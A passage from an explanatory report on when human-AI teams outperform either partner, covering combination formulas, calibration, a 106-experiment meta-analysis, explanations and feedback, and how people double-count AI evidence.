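| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Larger contrast, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Larger contrast, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

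The doctors use the algorithm equally well in both versions, but they beat it only in the version with the larger contrast. If they instead trust the wrong partner in the smaller-contrast version, giving themselves a weight of 0.9 on type 1 and 0.1 on type 2, the joint error rises to 0.79, which is higher than the error of either alone.

Donahue and colleagues give an exact condition, which amounts to requiring that this gain be positive:

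gain over the AI = Cov(w, a − h) − (H − A) × average w

In this formula, a and h are the AI's and the person's errors on each type, A and H are their overall averages, and the AI is more accurate overall. The covariance is large when the person's answer gets more weight on the types where the AI does relatively badly. The other term is the accuracy lost by giving weight to the person, who is less accurate overall. The gain is 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.05 grades with the larger contrast, but the smaller contrast gives 0.100 − 0.125 = −0.025 grades, a small loss.

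A joint gain is possible even when both partners make larger errors on the same type of case. Suppose the doctor's error is 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, while the algorithm's is 0.53 on type 1 and 0.47 on type 2. The same weights again produce a joint error of 0.45, because the gap between their errors still varies by the same amount.

This kind of synergy can leave some patients worse off. In the larger-contrast version, the combination's error for type 2 patients was 0.46, while the doctor's alone was 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that when a combination of this form beats both partners overall, it cannot improve on the unaided person for every type. If the types correspond to groups such as men and women, one group may get worse care even though the average improves.

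The proofs assume that the pair never does better on a type of case than the better partner does on that type. This assumption excludes cases where the partners' errors cancel. If one partner values a house $20,000 too high and the other $20,000 too low, the plain average of their estimates is exactly right, even though its weights are fixed.

### Using confidence to choose

Often nobody knows in advance which partner will do better on which cases, and the obvious guide is how confident each one is. Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, events a forecaster gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. But calibration isn't enough, as an invented example shows. A doctor and an AI both estimate, for each of 15 patients, the chance of an infection.

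| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Actually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. Each gives ten patients a 90% chance of infection, and nine of those ten are infected. Each gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of those five are infected. Working alone and treating anything above 50% as an infection, each partner diagnoses 12 of the 15 patients correctly. A pair that follows the more confident partner diagnoses only 11 correctly, because it is wrong about both patients on whom the partners disagree. Averaging the two estimates leads to the same mistakes.

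Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns the partners' calibrated estimates into yes-or-no answers will do worse than the weaker partner in some situation, unless it essentially always follows the same partner. It is always safe, however, to follow a calibrated partner who is completely certain, so one partner could decide and the other override only obvious errors. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that such rules usually fail. But to guarantee a gain, a pair needs to know something about how the partners' answers are related, such as that they are independent or how often each has been right when they disagreed.

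In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed a statistical method for combining a person's answer with a machine's. They applied it to classifying pictures into 16 categories. The machine gives a probability for every category, while the person gives only a choice and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The method assumes that both partners have a hidden score for each category, which tends to be higher for the correct one. It uses cases with known answers to estimate how strongly the partners' scores correlate. For a new picture, it then infers the probability of each category from the two answers.

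Let h and m be the strengths of the person and the machine, meaning how far the correct category's score tends to stand out relative to random scatter. If ρ is the correlation between their scores and the scatter is equal, the strength of the pair is

r = √[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

A larger r means higher accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues count a gain only if the mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a different test from synergy. They estimated correlations of roughly 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines. With these correlations, and every partner's strength set to 1, the mixed pair has an r of 1.23, two people 1.11 and two machines 1.08. If the machines' strength rises to 1.5, two machines reach 1.62 and narrowly beat the mixed pair's 1.59. If human and machine scores were uncorrelated, the mixed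 pair would reach 1.80 and win again. The less the partners' scores correlate, the larger the accuracy gap between them can be before the mixed pair loses its advantage.

The formula is more favourable when the comparison is with each partner alone:

r² − m² = (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²)

This is never negative, so an ideal combination at least matches the machine, and it fails to improve on it only when ρ equals h/m. The same holds for the person. But the result depends on knowing both strengths and the correlation. A doctor who combines two opinions in their head doesn't know these values, and may be prone to correlation neglect, treating AI advice as new evidence when it rests on evidence they have already used.

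To test the method, Steyvers and colleagues distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise and collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people. They paired these with the output of five image-recognition networks, which they had retrained to varying degrees. Mixed pairs, made up of one person and one network, were the least correlated and usually did well. But they beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the network fell within a fairly narrow range. Information about confidence made mixed pairs more accurate. At the highest noise level, they were right 74.8% of the time with both the people's confidence ratings and the networks' probabilities, 73.8% without the ratings and 70.1% without the probabilities.

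Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried a simpler version with language models. They used answers from 171 neuroscientists, who had to tell a real research abstract from a copy with altered results. Three Llama 2 models each did the same task more accurately than the neuroscientists. The researchers combined the answers, weighting each by its confidence and by what had worked in other cases. Adding a person still improved every team of one, two or three models. Without the confidence scores, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

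That is good evidence that a weaker partner can contribute, but it came from favourable conditions. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and test items to keep the gap between people and models small, because a much stronger partner may leave the weaker one nothing to add. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and today's models are far stronger. In both experiments, a formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to believe the model.

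### When the AI's reliability is unknown

Both formulas were fitted to cases with known answers. A scientist using a new model to predict the result of an untried experiment may have no such cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when this scientist can be certain that using the model's forecasts will improve their average performance. In this report's terms, that is guaranteed augmentation, which doesn't require the pair to beat the AI alone.

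The scientist is assumed to know how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the model's forecasts resemble them. They don't know how closely the model's forecasts track the truth, only that the covariance between those forecasts and the truth is above some minimum, δ. If the scientist's and model's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a joint gain is certain. To combine the forecasts, the scientist removes the part of the model's forecast that they could have predicted from their own, then adds a cautious fraction of the remainder to their own forecast.

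If the errors may be positively correlated, a guarantee exists only when

γ < δ × (variance of the person's error / variance of the person's forecasts)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the scientist considers possible. If error accounts for half the variance in a poor forecaster's predictions, γ can be up to half of δ. For an expert whose error accounts for a tenth, it has to be below a tenth of δ. Experts therefore have the most difficulty being sure that a model will help them. If the scientist knew the model's reliability, almost any new information in its forecasts would be useful, as in the ideal combination above.

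Byun and Wilder then measured these correlations with OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments. Both correlations are positive, which makes a joint gain harder to achieve. The near-perfect correlation on ForecastBench may reflect something unusual about the dataset, because people's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and the model's had 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

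They also tried to make the models' errors more different by changing the instructions, for instance by asking for contrarian reasoning or for factors that others might have missed. Contrarian reasoning roughly halved the error correlation on ForecastBench, to 0.498, but most of the other instructions changed it little. Only one of 12 attempts turned a positive correlation negative. That attempt used contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, and it made the model's own forecasts less accurate. Yet combining those forecasts with people's predictions gave about 6% less squared error than the best forecast based on people's predictions alone, and it also worked better than using the model's ordinary forecasts in the combination. The improvement is small, but it shows that a less accurate forecast can be more useful to combine with people's predictions than a more accurate one.

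### Different information and different abilities

Changing a model's instructions can make its errors less like people's, but not reliably, so builders may have to consider why people and models make different mistakes. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, identify two sources of these differences. The partners may have different information, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient and the AI has only the scan. They may also have different abilities to process the same information.

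Hemmer and colleagues separate the gain that a pair could achieve from the gain it does achieve. They imagine 25 decisions, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, including 5 that both get wrong. An oracle that always chose the better of the two answers would make only those 5 errors, 8 fewer than the AI alone. This gain is the "inherent" potential. The remaining 5 errors are "collaborative" potential, which the pair can realise only by finding an answer that neither had. For example, if a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI detects no cancer, comparing their evidence might lead them to diagnose a benign tumour.

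In an experiment on the effect of giving people information the AI lacked, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. Everyone saw the same basic data as the AI, and about half also saw a photograph of each house.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
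| Both together | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Share of inherent potential realised | 34% | 45% |

Only the group with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. The photographs increased the potential gain, and people also achieved a larger share of it. In this group, using the better partner's information reduced the error by an average of $27,860 per house, but poor adjustments elsewhere added back $12,789.

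The experiment on different abilities used noisy photographs from the dataset of Steyvers and colleagues. The researchers trained one AI to classify them in the ordinary way. For a second, complementary AI, they added human answers to the training data to encourage it to do well on pictures that people find hard. Each AI misclassified 4 of the 15 test pictures (26.7%), and people alone misclassified about 30%. The joint error fell to 24.7% for the 76 participants who worked with the ordinary AI and to 14.6% for the 68 who worked with the complementary one.

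The inherent potential was almost four times as large with the complementary AI, at 24.8 percentage points against 6.4. People also realised a larger share of it, 89% against 58%. A likely reason is that this AI's mistakes fell on pictures that people found easy, so they could see that it was wrong. Differences of this kind may therefore make it easier to decide whose answer to use, as well as increasing the possible gain.

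The researchers selected the 15 pictures so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them but make different errors. On the full test set, the complementary AI was less accurate, misclassifying 33.8% of pictures compared with 26.7% for the ordinary one. The experiment doesn't establish whether people would still have done better with the complementary AI on the full set.

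## What 106 experiments found on average

The experiments with house prices and noisy photographs show that synergy is possible, but not how common it is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into an overall estimate. Their search returned 5,126 papers. The 74 that met their conditions appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and described 106 experiments.

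### How the meta-analysis combined them

A paper qualified only if it reported an original experiment and gave results for the person alone, the AI alone and both together. This excluded experiments that compared people with and without AI but never tested the AI alone. A paper also had to give the number of participants and either how widely their results varied or enough information to work that out.

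Many experiments tried several versions of a system or scored performance in several ways, so the 106 experiments produced 370 comparisons, each with its own Hedges' g. Comparisons within an experiment often share participants, such as a single group working without AI. Treating them as 370 independent results would exaggerate the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which amounts to

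g = μ + u + v + e

Here μ is the average effect across all experiments, and u is how far one experiment's true effect lies from that average. The term v is how far one comparison lies from the others in the same experiment, and e is the chance error from testing a limited number of people. The model gives more weight to comparisons with less chance error. It does not account for how many cases each participant judged, although some experiments measured accuracy on 15 images and others on as many as 500.

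### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

On average, the experiments found augmentation but not synergy. The pair's g was 0.64 compared with the person alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 compared with whichever partner did better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the insurer in the earlier example got effects of this size and its scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, its staff would score about 5 points higher with the AI than without it, but about 2 points lower than either the staff or the AI alone, whichever did better.

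The pair also beat the weaker partner by a wide margin (g = 1.14). The pair's typical score was therefore between the two partners' scores, closer to the better one.

The synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any single experiment or paper. They found no sign of publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished, in the synergy results, but they found some in the augmentation results, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high. The synergy estimate is probably slightly too low, because its baseline is whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, and when the two are close, the higher score is partly luck.

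Results varied widely around the average. The share of variation not due to chance error, estimated by a statistic called I², was 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for augmentation. The model in Vaccaro and colleagues' supplement puts the variance of the true synergy effects at 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve centred on −0.23, about 42% of them are above zero. Similarly, the pair outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of the 315 comparisons (44%) that measured accuracy on decision tasks. Synergy was therefore common, and the average is a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform.

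About three quarters of the variation in synergy was between experiments, and about a quarter was between comparisons within the same experiment. This suggests that the choice of task, people and AI mattered more than the variations researchers tried within an experiment.

### Who was better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features that went with better or worse results.

| Comparisons | Number | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
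|---|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI gave explanations | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| AI gave no explanations | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| AI's confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

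Results differed most by whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair usually outperformed both when the person was better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Yet people gained more from having the AI when it was the better partner, with a g for augmentation of 0.74, against 0.40 when the person was better. A company that compares its staff with and without AI may therefore see the largest improvement on the tasks it would gain most from automating.

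In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. A simpler explanation is that people keep some of their own answers whatever the AI advises, which lowers accuracy more when the AI is much better than they are. That could explain the losses but not the gains. Choosing at random, as in the coin-flip example, would not have produced gains, so people in the successful experiments must have had some ability to pick the better answer.

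### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their explanation with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Online workers each judged 30 items in one of three tasks: deciding whether hotel reviews were genuine, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds from ten species. The researchers simulated an AI that got 22 of the 30 items right (73%) in every task.

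| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On this account, people were poor at spotting fake reviews, so they were also poor at knowing when to trust the AI about them. They were good at identifying birds, so they could tell when the AI had made a mistake.

The experiment only partly supports this, because the joint scores appear to come from participants who had extra help. Cabrera and colleagues had concentrated the AI's mistakes in certain kinds of item, such as very short reviews and two similar species of woodpecker. On these items, some participants saw a warning that gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of item. This group did about 14 points better on reviews and 8 points better on birds than people working alone, which closely matches the table. Participants who saw the AI's answers without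 the warnings did not do significantly better overall on any task than people working alone.

When identifying woodpeckers, people who saw the AI's answers without warnings were less accurate than people working alone. They could presumably have told the birds apart, but the AI's wrong answers misled them. People who saw the warnings avoided this loss. Skill at the task helped people find the right answer once they doubted the AI, but it did not reliably make them doubt it.

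Participants could have done well on the hotel reviews without any skill at the task. Each review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right about only 20% of one kind of review, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answer on every review with a warning and accepted it on all the others would have got 26 of 30 right (87%). But the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews that carried them. Participants improved mainly by following the AI on the other reviews.

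People were also better than the AI on the satellite images, scoring about 90% alone, but Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference between people working alone and with the AI. This suggests that being better than the AI isn't enough for the pair to gain. They think people could already spot the AI's errors in this task and had little left to gain. A pair can improve on a person only where the person is wrong, which was about 10% of the satellite images and 19% of the birds. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small gain.

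### Decisions and creative work

In decision tasks, participants chose from a set of options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as text or code. The average for creation tasks was positive but not clearly different from zero, because there were only 34 comparisons. The difference between the two task types was statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI than decision tasks do. A person can supply the idea for a picture or document while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, both gave a complete answer and the person had to pick one. Only three experiments set a division of work in advance. Their average g was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

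Two of the three show how much the division of work matters. In one, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and corrected the features it relied on, and the AI then made the assessment. These assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the other, an AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch.

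The AI's relative weakness in creation tasks may also help explain their advantage. The pair beat the AI alone by a g of 1.07 in creation tasks and only 0.22 in decision tasks, which suggests that the AI was often the weaker partner in creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so they cannot tell how much of the difference came from the type of task and how much from the AI's relative weakness. If the AI's weakness was important, the advantage may have shrunk as models have become better at writing and programming since 2023.

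### Explanations and outcome feedback

Researchers have worked hard to make AI systems explain their answers or display their confidence, hoping that people will then know when to follow them. Neither feature made a significant difference in the meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give both less attention.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 papers to see what participants had a chance to learn. In the typical experiment, people completed a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback. Without it, people can judge whether an explanation sounds convincing but have little chance to learn whether convincing explanations usually accompany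 correct answers.

| Comparisons | Number | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues averaged the results of many statistical models, some of which allowed for publication bias, and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. Among studies with explanations, synergy was higher by 0.60 when people also got feedback, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Because the interval for the combination includes zero, the evidence that explanations with feedback produce synergy is weaker than the evidence that explanations alone don't.

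This comparison does not show that feedback caused the difference, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, researchers may offer it more often in tasks with clear answers, which may also be easier to learn. The 24 comparisons that combined explanations with feedback came from only four studies, according to Berger and colleagues' list of the ten. If those four used people and AI systems of similar ability, they could have found more synergy even if the feedback had no effect. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

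Some evidence from within experiments suggests that people learn to work with an AI. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants agreed more with a better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals about its performance. Cabrera and colleagues also found improvement among people who saw warnings on the hotel reviews, although their experiment is not among the ten with outcome feedback. These participants' accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. If it rose steadily at that rate and averaged 69%, it would end near 78%, above the AI's 73%. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it shows how an average over 30 cases can hide synergy that people achieve only towards the end.

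Even if feedback works, it comes late or not at all in many workplaces, such as clinics. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

### When even an ideal participant could not find the best answer

Participants may also perform poorly because experimenters have not told them enough. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of decisions with AI, taken from an earlier survey that overlaps only partly with the 74 papers. In 39 of the studies, the task had a right answer that participants were uncertain about, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and 3 of those did so in only some of their conditions.

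Hullman and colleagues consider information to be enough if a perfectly rational person could use it to find the choice with the best expected score. This person needs to know the options, the possible outcomes, how the experimenter will score each choice, and how the AI's output relates to the truth. The best choice can still turn out badly. For example, taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain is a good decision even if it stays dry.

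Their main example is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see details of a flight and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. They know that the AI is 80% accurate and that they will lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or reject a punctual one. They do not know how often flights are delayed.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and that it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance that this one will be late is 80%, and the participant should reject it. If only 10% are late, the chance is

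(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

and the participant should book it. Displaying the AI's confidence would help only if participants knew that it meant the chance that this particular prediction was right. Without that information, a researcher who counts how often people follow wrong predictions may describe a reasonable guess as over-reliance.

Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often told participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Cabrera and colleagues similarly told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, when it was right on only 73% of the items.

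The criticism does not overturn the average of −0.23. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that people performed better or worse with an AI, even if their instructions were incomplete. But if the instructions were incomplete, the experiment cannot show that people reasoned badly, because better instructions might have removed some of the loss. Finding out why people follow wrong advice requires experiments designed to separate the possible reasons.

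### What the experiments left out

The meta-analysis covers few systems like today's chat models. Its search ended in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. The AI offered a single solution in 283 of the 370 comparisons, and only 8 comparisons let participants ask for help when they wanted it. A person who can question a model may find its mistakes more easily, or may hear a more persuasive case for a wrong answer. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release on the reanalysis, describes its relevance to language models as an open question. Later experiments have tested chat models directly.

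The inclusion rule also excluded any task that either the person or the AI could not attempt alone, such as the exercise in the Bloom trial. This ruled out projects that neither could complete separately, where working together has the most obvious value. The average therefore applies only to tasks that either partner could, in principle, do without the other.

All 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online experiments, rather than real workplaces, and participants did one task at a time. Employees may use the same system for months, know things about a case that the system does not, and face consequences for mistakes. But they may also be busier and check its output less carefully. These differences make it hard to predict whether workplace results would be better or worse.

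Most of the experiments also scored average performance, which can fail to capture the main reason for keeping a person involved. One referee of the meta-analysis argued, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people supervise AI in high-stakes work to catch rare but serious errors. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, two of them fatal, while the AI and a person together make 15, none of them fatal. Adding the person lowers average accuracy but prevents the fatal errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for the severity of different errors. Such measures would require much longer experiments, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a session of 30 cases.

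## How people weigh a model's advice

People who make the final decision after seeing an AI's output can over-rely on it, following its advice when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting its advice when it is right. The same person often does both, so telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, tends to reduce one error and increase the other.

Suppose a doctor reads a chest X-ray and then sees an AI's estimate of the chance of pneumonia. The doctor must still take four steps to reach a diagnosis, and a different error can occur at each.

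| Step | What the doctor has to do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view | Read the X-ray and decide how sure they are | Adopting the advice without forming a view |
| Judge reliability | Estimate how often the AI is right about cases like this | Trusting advice because it sounds convincing |
| Judge what is new | Work out how much of the AI's evidence they have already used | Correlation neglect |
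| Combine | Give each source its proper weight | Giving the AI too much or too little weight |

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to a chat model affects how people decide whether they know enough to answer a question. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about films and could decline to answer any of them.

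The researchers wanted to separate the effect of having advice from the benefit of good advice, so they needed questions a model would get wrong. They asked about small visual details that online text rarely mentions, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all such questions wrong. In the first experiment, participants could put each question to the model. In the other four, they saw one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier.

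When accuracy earned no money, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the model and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that also measured confidence, access to the model cut the share of questions people declined to answer from 17% to 1% and raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. About 55% of responses were wrong without the model and 89% with it. Correct answers also became rarer, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

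The researchers chose questions on which the advice would fail, so the fall to 9.2% doesn't show how much chat models harm accuracy in general. They also tried the questions on three newer models, which all failed the vehicle question but often got the others right. Participants got no warning that the advice was poor, and those used to good answers from chat models had some reason to follow it. A model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones, so people may not notice when they have asked a question it cannot answer correctly.

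### Explanations that persuade

An AI's explanations could help people judge its reliability if they were noticeably weak when its answers were wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with language software that predates today's chat models. Earlier experiments had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues instead chose test items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

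Online workers classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, which either highlighted influential words in the review or gave a short argument for an answer. Each group had about 100 people, who learned after each item whether they had been right.

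On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Every group with AI help achieved synergy on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net change was small.

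For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 30% of those judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering logic questions.

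The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which presented the case for both leading answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI's accuracy on the beer reviews helps explain why. It was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half, so a person who became generally suspicious of it would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. In the more confident half it was right on 24 of 25, and people got no warning about the one it got wrong.

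### Counting the same evidence twice

Even someone who knows exactly how reliable a model is can misread its agreement. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and a person's evidence then favours one of them by 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A model also reports odds of 3 to 1 for that answer. If it used separate evidence, the person should multiply the odds, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If it used the same evidence, its report adds nothing, and the probability is still 75%. Multiplying the odds in that case is an error called correlation neglect, and it makes the person overconfident.

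*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how valuable separate evidence can be. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%, but after two flags based on independent evidence it is 83.1%. If both flags came from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the chance would still be 6.5%, and a doctor who took the second flag as confirmation would treat about 14 healthy patients for every ill one.

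Double counting can also reverse a correct decision when the person has evidence that the model lacks. Suppose an X-ray favours pneumonia by 3 to 1, but the patient's history counts against it by 5 to 1. The doctor combines these into odds of 3 to 5, a 37.5% chance of pneumonia. An AI that has seen only the X-ray reports odds of 3 to 1. If the doctor multiplies the two odds together, the result is 9 to 5, a 64% chance, and the doctor diagnoses pneumonia. The chance is still 37.5%, because the doctor had already taken the X-ray into account.

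### Why a more capable model can do more harm

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It concerns questions with two possible answers that are equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of many independent cues, which can be treated as equally informative. The person has some of these cues and the AI has some, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person also learns exactly how strongly the AI's evidence points each way. They then combine the two sources using the logarithms of the odds, so that multiplying odds becomes adding:

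combined log-odds = w₁ × person's log-odds + w₂ × AI's log-odds

The weights depend on how well the person allows for the overlap and on their trust in the AI. Trust is a number that multiplies the weight on the AI's evidence, so 1 leaves the weight unchanged and 0.5 halves it. A person who allows fully for the overlap and has a trust of 1 combines the evidence ideally, and the ideal combination is never worse than the better partner alone. Any loss therefore comes from how the person uses the evidence.

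At the other extreme, a person who ignores the overlap completely has w₁ = 1 and w₂ equal to their trust. Suppose this person has 100 cues, which make them right 76.0% of the time, and a trust of 1. If they already have 90% of the AI's cues, Kong and colleagues' formula gives these results:

| AI's cues | New to the person | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 58.8% | 75.4% |
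| 30 | 3 | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 80 | 8 | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| 110 | 11 | 77.1% | 76.9% |

An AI with 30 cues is more capable than one with 10, but it does the person more harm. Equally informative cues should get equal weight, but the 27 shared cues count twice and the person's other 73 count once. The three new cues are too few to make up for this distortion. An AI with 100 cues shares 90 of the person's, so nearly all of the person's cues count twice, their weights are almost equal, and the new cues produce a small gain. An AI with 110 cues does better alone, because the person's weighting of the evidence loses more accuracy than their own cues add.

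Some under-trust can help because it shrinks the double counting. With the 30-cue AI, a person with a trust of 0.5 is right 75.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% at a trust of 1 and 73.4% at a trust of 2. In general, a weak AI can harm someone who ignores overlap only if

overlap > 1 − trust/2

More than half of the AI's evidence has to be redundant at a trust of 1, and more than three quarters at a trust of 0.5. But when trust is low, people also underuse good advice, so the AI alone starts to outperform the pair at a lower level of capability.

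These losses are small, and in this yes-or-no model the pair can do worse than the better partner but never worse than both. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the research, reports more broadly that high overlap and strong neglect make the team worse than either partner alone. That can happen with numerical estimates, which Amin and colleagues also analyse. For one set of values in their formula, with an equally capable person and AI and 85% of the AI's evidence redundant, the average squared error is 0.50 for each alone and 0.52 for both together. Double counting pushes an estimate too far, which makes it less accurate even when the direction is right, whereas a yes-or-no answer gets the same score however overconfident the person is.

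Kong and colleagues also conclude that if a person and an AI share any evidence, a sufficiently capable AI will perform better alone than a person who uses its advice but neglects the overlap. This follows from their assumptions, one of which is that the person never learns to use the AI better.

### How much weight people give

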